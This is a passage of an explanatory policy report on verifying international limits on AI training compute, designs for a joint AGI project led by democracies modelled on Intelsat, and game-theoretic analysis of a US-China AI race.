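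To judge whether a declaration is complete, the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and what the agency learns from other sources, such as the news or other states. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the agency's tools and found that some could work for AI. The easiest to copy is a database that collects public reports about nuclear activity twice a day, because researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre would be harder, because some authority would have to compel the owners to provide it.

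AI has no agreed significant quantity, because nobody knows how much computing would give a state a decisive advantage.

### Counting the chips

Every hidden data centre needs chips, and few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips first and relying less on searches for secret buildings.

Inspectors would have a good chance of tracking future chips, because only a few companies carry out key steps in making them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. States could shut down any factory that inspectors were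 unable to watch. But China would have to let inspectors into its chip factories, whose output foreigners can estimate only roughly.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and the large data centres that Epoch AI identified from public sources hold only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

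Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand records. MIRI's draft treaty would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium dissolved in a tank, since they come in whole units with serial numbers. But a register that was 99.9 percent complete would still miss about 20,000 of the 20.2 million chips, enough for ten hidden clusters of 2,000.

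The missing chips would probably not be a random sample, either, because smugglers avoid leaving honest records. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments may refuse to list the chips in military data centres, and that a state expecting an agreement could stockpile chips beforehand. Inspectors who count chips as they leave the factory would miss that stockpile, because it left before the counting began.

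### What a hidden site looks like from outside

The other approach is to look for the buildings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by what they require. Some, such as satellite surveillance, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Others need its permission, and others depend on special rules for hardware.

The largest data centres are easy to find by satellite. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes a site with about as much computing power as 151,000 H100s, whose computing equipment draws 133 megawatts. In one image, blurred colours on the cooling fans showed that they were turning, and cars stood at the entrances, so the buildings were probably in use. Analysts can also count the fans and cooling units to estimate a site's power capacity. A commercial satellite has also photographed the heat escaping from a Bitcoin-mining centre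 in Rockdale, Texas, in enough detail to distinguish features 3.5 metres across. Large sites need heavy power lines as well, and according to MIRI's draft treaty, it is unlikely that any big data centre now runs on buried ones.

Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Chance of detection |
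|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual for a building this small | Good |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Very low |

The 10-megawatt limit comes largely from one test of a program that searches satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to fix the limit exactly, and intelligence agencies have better images than the public does.

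A state could also hide chips underground or inside a working factory, where their heat and power use would attract less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out with full confidence, although one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

An undeclared data center is less likely to be built under water than at a disguised site on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which considers an underwater training run on 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted it 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. An underwater project would need many spare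 parts and connections. Its heat would probably show at the surface only in calm, shallow water, but satellites could still spot the construction work, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables.

Electricity records could reveal a building that uses the same large amount of power day and night, as a data centre does, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also fit this pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Foreign inspectors would also need the host country's power companies to share their records, and a government hiding a data centre could falsify the records or build its own generators.

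Employees, suppliers of a data centre's other specialised components, local officials who issue building permits, and residents who post photographs may notice signs that satellites miss. A small site produces fewer of these signs because it employs fewer people and needs fewer deliveries.

Challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice, can resolve questions that photographs leave open. But inspectors must already know which building to visit, and the world has between 1,300 and 30,000 known data centres of 1 megawatt or more. Delay also helps a cheater more than it would in a nuclear inspection, because removed chips leave nothing like the traces of nuclear material that inspectors can find in dust samples. Two thousand chips fit in about 250 servers, which the owner could load onto trucks before the inspectors arrived. The empty building would still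 have unusually large power and cooling equipment, but the owner could say that it was for something else.

### How fast hidden chips could finish a run

A training run at the cap in MIRI's draft treaty takes about 29,000 chip-days on H100s. A cheater with 2,000 hidden chips would finish one in about two weeks. Such a site would draw roughly 2 megawatts, making it far too small for satellites to find reliably.

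Better algorithms and data shorten the run, because they reduce the computing needed to reach the same capability. If *N* chips do the work and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the time needed after *t* years is

29,000 / (*N* × *g*ᵗ) days

With *g* equal to 3, the rate that MIRI's draft cites, the two weeks shrink to about 1.6 days after two years.

Most recent estimates of *g* are higher, though they vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and finds a median of about ten, but describes this method as quite unreliable because there are so few data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60 from how much less computing later models need to match a level that others have already reached. This measure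 is useful for judging a cheater who wants to catch up, and who can learn from existing models, but less useful for judging one who wants to get ahead.

Anson Ho's estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, is probably the best current one, because it takes most of this evidence into account. Ho's best guess is a factor of ten a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. After two years at that rate, the run on 2,000 hidden chips would take about three and a half hours. It would take 3.6 days at a factor of two a year, and about eight minutes at fifty.

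These figures may overstate what a small secret project could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A cheater with few chips would therefore gain less from new methods than a large company, and a cap on everyone's training might slow progress. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for larger runs are extrapolations. Ho thinks better data also explain much of the progress, and a small project could use better data too.

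Like the IAEA's estimates for bomb parts, the formula assumes that everything is ready. A real cheater would first have to collect data, connect the chips and fix faults. The cap is also well below the level of today's best models, so one run at the cap would not be a breakout.

Even so, governments could not rely on catching the run in progress. Under MIRI's draft, an accused government has five days to explain itself. Two years into the agreement, the run would finish before that deadline at every rate in Ho's range. Governments would have a better chance of finding the chips, because a cheater has to buy, house and connect them long before training starts. They therefore have to start searching for idle or disguised chips before any forbidden work begins.

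The breakout time can shrink even if nobody improves an algorithm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which both sides keep acquiring chips. A country that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips, so it needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. In one case, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring that country then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

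Suppose investigators have a 10 percent chance of finding a secret project each month. Over 12 months they have a 72 percent chance of finding it, but only 37 percent over 4.4 months. To get back to 72 percent, they would have to raise the monthly chance to about 25 percent. A limit on chip production would keep the breakout time from shrinking this way.

Having fewer new chips would also help if the agreement collapsed. Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that a cap could hold many competitors close together, just short of a dangerous advance. If the cap then ended, those competitors would have less computing power to race with.

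### What has no close nuclear counterpart

If inspectors find stolen plutonium, they can take it away, but seizing one copy of a model's weights may leave others in use. Barnett points out that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it has. This makes the third question, about disruption, much harder to answer. Bombing a secret enrichment plant can destroy years of work, but once a training run has finished, bombing the data centre may destroy only one copy of the model, so states would have to act before the run ended.

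A cheater can also divide a training run among several sites, whereas a bomb needs a certain amount of material in one place. Chips in a training run constantly exchange data, which used to tie large runs to a single building. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that lets training across distant data centres use network capacity about 100 times more efficiently. If a run were split among ten sites with 200 chips each, each site would draw only about 0.2 megawatts. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, so these sites would be hard to pick out by their power use.

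As a countermeasure, inspectors could physically limit how fast data enters and leaves a declared group of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users but too little for joint training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example with groups of 128 chips. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Internet providers could also look for traffic typical of joint training, though a skilled cheater might disguise it.

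MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* says such a project is highly unlikely to stay secret from all the available methods at once. This is plausible for a project with hundreds of tiny sites, because each one adds purchases and people who might talk. It is less convincing for a government with a handful of military bases. MIRI's summary of earlier work warned that monitoring large data centres gives cheaters a reason to spread training across smaller ones.

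Research is the hardest of the three to detect. Nuclear technology had a slow version of this problem. Gas centrifuges made secret enrichment easier because they need smaller buildings and far less electricity than the diffusion plants of the 1940s, but a bomb still needed about the same amount of enriched uranium. A better training method reduces the amount of computing a model needs, and it may exist only as a few pages of code.

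### How long the search could keep up

Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips and monitoring known data centres to keep working fairly well as training gets cheaper. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Barnett similarly thinks the whole verification system would become unworkable if a dangerous model needed only a single consumer graphics card. Optimists can reply that only large sites can train the most advanced models, and that these sites are still visible.

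Both positions can be true for a while, and the formula gives a rough idea of how long. A hidden site with 2,000 H100s, small enough for satellites to miss, could today complete a training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. The largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026. The table shows how long better methods would take to close the gap, and how long they would take if a decisive advantage required a run 100 times larger.

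| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until the site can match a 10²⁶ FLOP run of today | Until it can match a 10²⁸ FLOP run of today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 years | 11 years |
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 7 years |
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 3 years |
| 50 times | 8 months | 2 years |

The second column understates the time a cheater would need for a breakout, because models at that level already exist and matching them brings no lead. The run size in the third column is a guess. Still, at Ho's central rate, searching for large buildings would remain a strong safeguard for perhaps one to three years. Harack and colleagues expect that just making checks on declared data centres possible will take a few years of serious effort, so the ability to find hidden ones could weaken before the rest of the system is ready.

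If investigators halved the number of chips that a cheater could hide, they would gain only about four months at a progress rate of ten and eight months at a rate of three. Slowing progress from ten to three would roughly double the times in the table, which supports MIRI's decision to restrict research as well as training.

Registering chips is still the sensible first step, because states can begin without trusting one another and the task becomes harder as chips spread. Barnett classifies losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse and further algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government that wants to keep the option of a verified limit therefore has reason to start its register years before deciding whether to adopt one.

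## A joint AI project led by democracies

Hidden data centres would matter less if no government had a large stock of advanced chips to hide. A joint project would partly achieve this, because one organisation would train the most advanced models for all its members. The atomic plan of 1946 was open to every country from the start, but most of the recent proposals for a joint AI project begin with the United States and a few democratic allies, which control much of the chip supply chain and already share secrets with one another.

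Forethought, a research organisation, has published one of the most detailed designs for a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite network. Its paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty in plain English, though the author expects many of the details to be wrong.

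### How Intelsat worked

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators that it wanted to build a satellite system. The Kennedy administration preferred a network that would also reach developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company instructed to set up a global system with other nations. Telecommunications companies owned half its shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

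Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how quickly the diplomacy went, with interim agreements signed in 1964, two years after Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act. The United States negotiated only with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. It kept the talks out of the UN because the Soviet Union might stall them and poorer countries would have wanted one vote per country. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc instead.

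Members paid for the satellites and shared the profits and the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the network, estimated from its telephone traffic. The estimate included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii and Guam increased the American share. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent however many countries joined.

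The United States could take ordinary decisions alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed partners with another 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the European bloc could block these decisions. On satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, however, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

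American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink. They agreed to renegotiate later in return for control in the early years, when members would choose the type of satellite. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent, had Intelsat's own staff manage the system after a transition, and made it easier for members to set up regional networks.

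Those networks, and later fibre-optic cables, took away much of Intelsat's business. It had to cut prices in rich countries to compete, and its rules did not allow it to charge poorer countries more, so it had to cut prices there too. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to subsidise a network that won friends abroad. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat shows that a country with a commanding lead may share control of a strategic technology before anyone forces it to. But members' armed forces kept separate satellite systems, and Intelsat did not have to stop outsiders from building their own. The rival network that the Soviet Union launched in 1971 stayed small and posed no danger. A rival AGI project could endanger everyone, so a joint AI project needs rules for outsiders, which Intelsat never had.

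### Who would own the AI project

The proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip factories, because its presence would make China less likely to join. It could invest later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization.

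| Shareholders | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Countries in good standing would receive their 10 percent free, with half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. All other shareholders would pay. If they split the cost of a trillion-dollar project in proportion to their equity, the United States would contribute about $580 billion and the eight partners together about $170 billion. Companies could buy shares and receive profits but would have no votes.

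The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop its models. Member countries could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only if the project approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. This threshold is a thousand times higher than the cap in MIRI's draft treaty and leaves room for a large private industry. The rule is harder to apply than a flat cap, because inspectors would have to judge what a model was learning. A companion note summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) favours restricting the most dangerous abilities while promoting useful ones such as forecasting, but leaves open whether this is technically feasible.

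### What the partners could block

As in Intelsat, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company that develops the models, deploying a model, releasing its weights, declaring that a country is not in good standing, and amending the treaty. The partners would also have a say in a model's basic principles, for example to prevent it from being loyal to a single country or person.

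Suppose the project has to decide whether to release a model's weights. The table assumes that every share carries a vote and that the eight partners hold equal shares of about 1.9 percent each. The last column shows whether an ordinary decision with the same support would pass.

| Who agrees | Votes | Founders | Release of weights | Ordinary decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | 1 | Fails | Passes |
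| The United States and seven partners | 65.1% | 8 | Fails | Passes |
| The United States and all eight partners | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| The United States, four partners and all other shareholders | 92.5% | 5 | Fails | Passes |
| The United States, five partners and all other shareholders | 94.4% | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States could block any decision. Any four partners could block the release, but a single partner could do so only if the non-founders also refused. If all nine founders agreed, the non-founders could not stop them, because their 33 percent is just short of a third.

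These safeguards depend on details that the proposal leaves unsettled. The requirement that six founders agree appears in the design but not in the draft treaty, which mentions only the two-thirds majority of votes. Later members would buy their 23 percent in stages. If unsold shares don't count, the United States would start with 52 of the 77 percent already issued, or 67.5 percent of the votes, which is enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The same would happen if companies, which cannot vote, bought the whole 23 percent. In either case, the partners might be unable to block anything under the treaty as drafted.

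The list of major decisions also has gaps. A two-thirds majority would set the project's overall safety policy, but the size and timing of each training run appear to be ordinary decisions. It is unclear whether "deploying" a model includes using it inside the project to help build its successor. If it does not, the United States could decide alone how fast AI improves itself, which may be the most important decision.

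### Dividing the chips and the weights

Votes would not restrain a government that seized the data centres, so the plan adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to "kill switches" that could shut the data centres down.

The project would also encrypt its model weights, if technically feasible, so that unlocking them would require six founders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest case, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government receives one point on the line. Any two governments can draw the line and read off the key, but one alone learns nothing, because lines through its point can cross the axis at any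 height. If the line is replaced with the curve of a degree-five polynomial, recovering the key takes six points.

This protects stored weights better than weights in use. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run a model, and the country hosting the chips might then be able to copy the weights. The kill switches are meant for such a case, but they would not delete a copy that had already been moved elsewhere. The switches might also let New Zealand halt a trillion-dollar project by itself. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. That would be a weaker deterrent, because a government that broke the agreement would keep its own chips.

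### A lead large enough to afford caution

Forethought and Belfield expect the largest AI projects to outgrow most private budgets. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030. Governments could share that cost, promise years ahead to buy chips, and remove legal obstacles to new power plants.

Forethought wants the project to fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. A threefold advantage would give a lead of about 6 to 10 months, and a tenfold advantage about 12 to 21 months, based on the formula and growth rates used earlier for export controls.

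The project could spend this time on safety. Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months would be valuable when AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves. To gain the lead, however, the project would first have to accelerate AI development. Forethought accepts AGI arriving sooner in exchange for more control over the final stages of development. The benefit depends on the members slowing down during those stages, which the draft treaty does not oblige them to do. A leader who expected a rival to catch up, or wanted to use the new systems quickly, could speed up instead.

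A joint project could also restrain its strongest member. An American president who controlled the only AGI could use it to dominate other countries or escape constraints at home. Partners would fear this, so they would have reason to insist on checks that American politicians might not demand from their own government.

### Whom inspectors would still have to watch

A complete monopoly would need little inspection of its members, because their officials and engineers would see much of the work from inside. Belfield argues that a joint project would have to tell its participants when a large training run was planned, how long it would last and which data it would use, so hiding a run would be harder than in a national project.

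Forethought's version reduces the need for inspection less than a complete monopoly would, because members could still buy advanced chips for their own use and someone would have to check that they stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP. Checking would be fairly easy at first. On the assumptions used earlier for MIRI's cap, 100,000 H100s would take more than nine months to reach the limit, and a site of that size would use roughly 100 megawatts, enough to be detectable by satellite.

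Outsiders are a harder problem, since they would have no staff inside the project and might not admit inspectors. Better algorithms would help them. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, in two years about 3,000 H100s could train a model in around three months that matches one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP today. A site with that many chips would draw only about 3 megawatts. The members could lower the limit, but they would then have the same trouble finding hidden chips as the parties to a verified cap. They would also have to guard against the theft of model weights.

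### Other designs

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. In that programme, an American company leads the work, and allies receive contracts and access according to what they pay. Washington would make the decisions in the AI partnership too. Allies would have no formal vote, but Washington would have to consult them because they could leave. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and expand if that succeeded. Chipmakers would then offer it their newest chips first, and perhaps eventually sell them to nobody else. The partnership could later sell its older chips to licensed companies.

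Belfield ranks this partnership against a private and a national project on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are judgements, and the partnership's advantages might not matter if it cannot be set up.

People often call such ideas a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of particle accelerators. CERN also built up its investment gradually, with each machine larger than the last. But its work has little military use, and it has included geopolitical rivals. Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because advanced AI is a strategic asset and the risk of espionage is high. CERN is a better model for a laboratory that studies AI safety or gives universities computing power, but such a laboratory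 would not replace the companies racing to build AGI.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own private developers to common standards rather than build a common laboratory. They would also share the benefits of AI with poorer countries and deny chips to states that stayed outside. International experts and other members would inspect each country's regulation, and a state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software. This plan asks less of governments than a joint project, but it leaves several companies racing and relies on governments to be strict with their national champions. O'Keefe also warns against sharing chips or model weights that a country could keep after leaving.

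Amodei has called for an "entente", a strategic alliance in which democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, deny key inputs to rivals and offer the benefits to countries that took their side. Its members would not have to own an AI developer jointly. The physicist Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so the winner of the race could lose control of what it built. A joint project avoids this objection only if it uses its lead to slow down.

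Another model, open global investment, would leave AGI development to one or more ordinary companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy their shares. The host country would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. This model relies on established property law instead of a new international body. Ownership would still be very unequal, since the rich own most shares. Supporters reply that a purely American government project would be even more unequal, because it would exclude about 96 percent of the world's people.

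| Design | Who owns the developer | Main purpose | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments, with non-voting private investors | A temporary monopoly on AGI | Nine founders, then others who accept the rules |
| Allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | A secure lead over rivals | Allied democracies |
| CERN for AI | Member states | Shared research and computing | Depends on the version, possibly including rivals |
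| Chips for Peace | Mostly private companies | Common safety rules and shared benefits | Most states that accept the rules |
| Entente | Private companies | A lead for democracies | Democracies, with benefits for supporters |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Wide ownership under existing law | Anyone who can buy shares |

### How China might respond

China could see a project in which the United States holds most of the votes as an attempt at permanent dominance. It might then spend more on its own programme, threaten the project's data centres or steal its models. Forethought proposes making it worthwhile for countries to stay out of the race. A country would be in good standing if it could show that it had not trained models above the limit without permission and had not attacked members. It would then receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share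 of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

However, the offer to China is small. If every country qualified, China's share of the free equity would be about 0.9 percent, nearly all of it because of its population. It could join as a later member, but even if it bought the entire 23 percent on sale, it would have about 24 percent of the votes, too few to block a major decision alone. The members would also decide whether China remained in good standing, so the governments it feared could take the benefits away. Beijing's reluctance to accept American H200 chips in 2026 suggests it would not readily depend on such an arrangement.

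Belfield argues that China would fear an allied project less than an American one, because a president who wanted to use AI for a surprise attack would have trouble keeping the plan secret from several governments and companies. The project could also show China edited versions of its risk assessments and safety tests, and might eventually admit inspectors. These measures could make war by miscalculation less likely, but they would not remove China's main grievance, that the United States and its allies would be ahead and would intend to stay ahead.

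### Secrets and security

Every additional member gives spies more people and buildings to target. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader thought a multilateral project might be unable to stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. The reply was that the project could limit its membership, impose strict security on its contractors and give each founder only an encrypted piece of the weights. Countries inside the project would also have less reason to build and publish rival models.

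The Manhattan Project gives some support to both sides. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps its most damaging spy, joined as a British citizen, but several Americans also passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield would put the allied project's data centres in the United States under American security. This would leave fewer sites to defend than dividing control of the equipment more evenly among members, but partners would lose the protection they get in Forethought's plan from hosting half of the chips.

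A joint project could still be safer than the companies that hold the models now. Protecting model weights against a hostile state might require background checks on employees' finances and private lives, limits on foreign travel, and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. Few companies would impose such measures unless their competitors had to do the same. Governments could require these measures, though some of the best researchers might leave.

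### Why Washington might act alone

The United States already leads in AI, and its government may see no reason to give eight other countries a say. In return, it would gain their money and researchers, and more secure access to their factories. It depends on allies more than it did in 1964, since no American company can replace ASML or do all of TSMC's work. Forethought suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did over satellites. They could threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a competing project.

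Such threats are hard to believe now. Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and Belfield regards an allied project without the United States as a distant second choice. Forethought thinks the threats would become more credible if governments expected AI to transform the world within a few years, because each would then fear losing everything. But the same belief would make the United States value sole control more. Intelsat's history does not show which effect would be stronger, since no government expected communications satellites to determine who ruled the world.

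American companies might resist as well. In the early 1960s AT&T could not launch satellites without the government's rockets, whereas today's AI companies own nearly all the chips they need. Buying the companies could cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke long court cases. Both Forethought and Belfield would therefore hire companies instead of nationalising them. Companies that did not win the contract would still be unhappy, because they could no longer compete to build the most advanced models. A share of the profits might compensate their investors, but their executives would lose their influence.

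### One organisation with enormous power

The founders have about 9 percent of the world's population but would hold 67 percent of the votes. If their project built a superintelligence first, it could become something like a world government that most people had no part in choosing. Forethought concedes that this is unrepresentative, but defends the plan as perhaps the best the United States would accept and as better than leaving the same power to one country. Belfield adds that only four or five companies and their partners could afford the largest training runs in 2024, and that much of the concentration would therefore happen anyway.

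That defence is persuasive if one developer will dominate anyway, but weaker if several companies would otherwise stay close together, since competition would then limit what any one of them could do. A single project's mistake could also affect everyone, and committees might slow its response to an emergency. The researcher who wrote Forethought's plan has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI follow its makers' intentions.

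Forethought would make the arrangements temporary. Members would have to negotiate permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat after nine years, but its lead in satellites was shrinking and it had expected to do so. A country that had just gained control of AGI might have a growing lead and little reason to give up control. Partners that wanted a larger share would probably have to secure it before AGI existed.

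### Steps by governments in 2025 and 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to American chips, came closest to an official list of members. All eight of Forethought's partner countries were in the top tier, as was Taiwan. After the Trump administration abandoned the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argued for keeping some kind of tiers in its replacement. Carnegie wanted better treatment for India, Israel and Poland, and suggested using chips to strike deals with countries that had not chosen a side. This would build a coalition around chip supply but give the partners no control over American AI.

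In December 2025 the United States and allies including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia signed the Pax Silica declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. It covers many of the same countries and inputs as Forethought's plan but did not create a joint AI developer.

The European Union has moved towards shared computing without the United States. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission compared this public-private partnership to a CERN for AI. If its chips were as fast as H100s, one gigafactory would need more than nine months to reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The gigafactories could give European governments some bargaining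 power with Washington, but the plan does not require anyone to stop training models elsewhere.

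## How a lack of checking feeds a race: the United States and China

China would not be a founder of either Forethought's project or Belfield's. The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, would still have to decide whether to race, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. A simple model shows how good the checks between them would have to be to make restraint worthwhile.

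### How likely detection has to be

Suppose each government can either hold back or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are invented. Without checks, this is the prisoner's dilemma again, and both governments race and get 1 instead of 3.

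Now suppose both have agreed to hold back. If one of them secretly races, the other has a chance *d* of noticing in time, and it then races too. The cheater gets 1 if the other side notices and 4 if it does not, so cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3. Restraint therefore pays if *d* is greater than 1/3. If racing alone is worth *T* instead of 4, the condition becomes

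*d* > (*T* − 3) / (*T* − 1)

When racing alone is worth 10, the chance of timely detection has to exceed 7/9, or about 78 percent. When racing alone is worth 20, the chance has to exceed 89 percent. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, a bigger prize requires better monitoring.

False alarms raise the chance of detection that an agreement needs. If there is a 10 percent chance that a mistaken accusation ends an honest agreement and starts a race, keeping the agreement is worth only 2.8, and the required chance of detection in the original example rises from 33 to 40 percent.

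The situation changes if the winner may lose control of its AI. Suppose a government values winning at 10 if it keeps control and at −10 if it does not. With a 40 percent chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 2 on average. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, even if nobody would notice cheating. But racing is still the best reply to racing, because it is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. Both governments may want to stop but race anyway because each fears that the other will race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

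Without checks, a government in this position should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Checks reduce the confidence it needs. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, and each side has a chance *d* of catching the other in time, holding back is the better choice when

*q* > (1 − *d*) / 2

With a 60 percent chance of detection, *q* only has to exceed 20 percent, because a government that misjudges its rival will probably find out before it is too late. Checks are therefore useful even between governments that do not want to cheat.

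The confidence a government needs depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If that outcome is worth −5 instead of 0, a government that cannot check on its rival needs to be about 86 percent confident that the rival will hold back. With a 60 percent chance of detection, it needs to be 60 percent confident. The model also assumes that joining a rival's race is better than staying out. A government that expects any winner to lose control of its AI, with disastrous results for everybody, might prefer to hold back alone.

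### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States prepared for a Soviet missile force that hardly existed. President Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 that the two countries let each other photograph their territory from the air, but Moscow dismissed this as espionage. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes could photograph only parts of the country, so the United States could not prove that he was lying. In August 1958 an American intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later.

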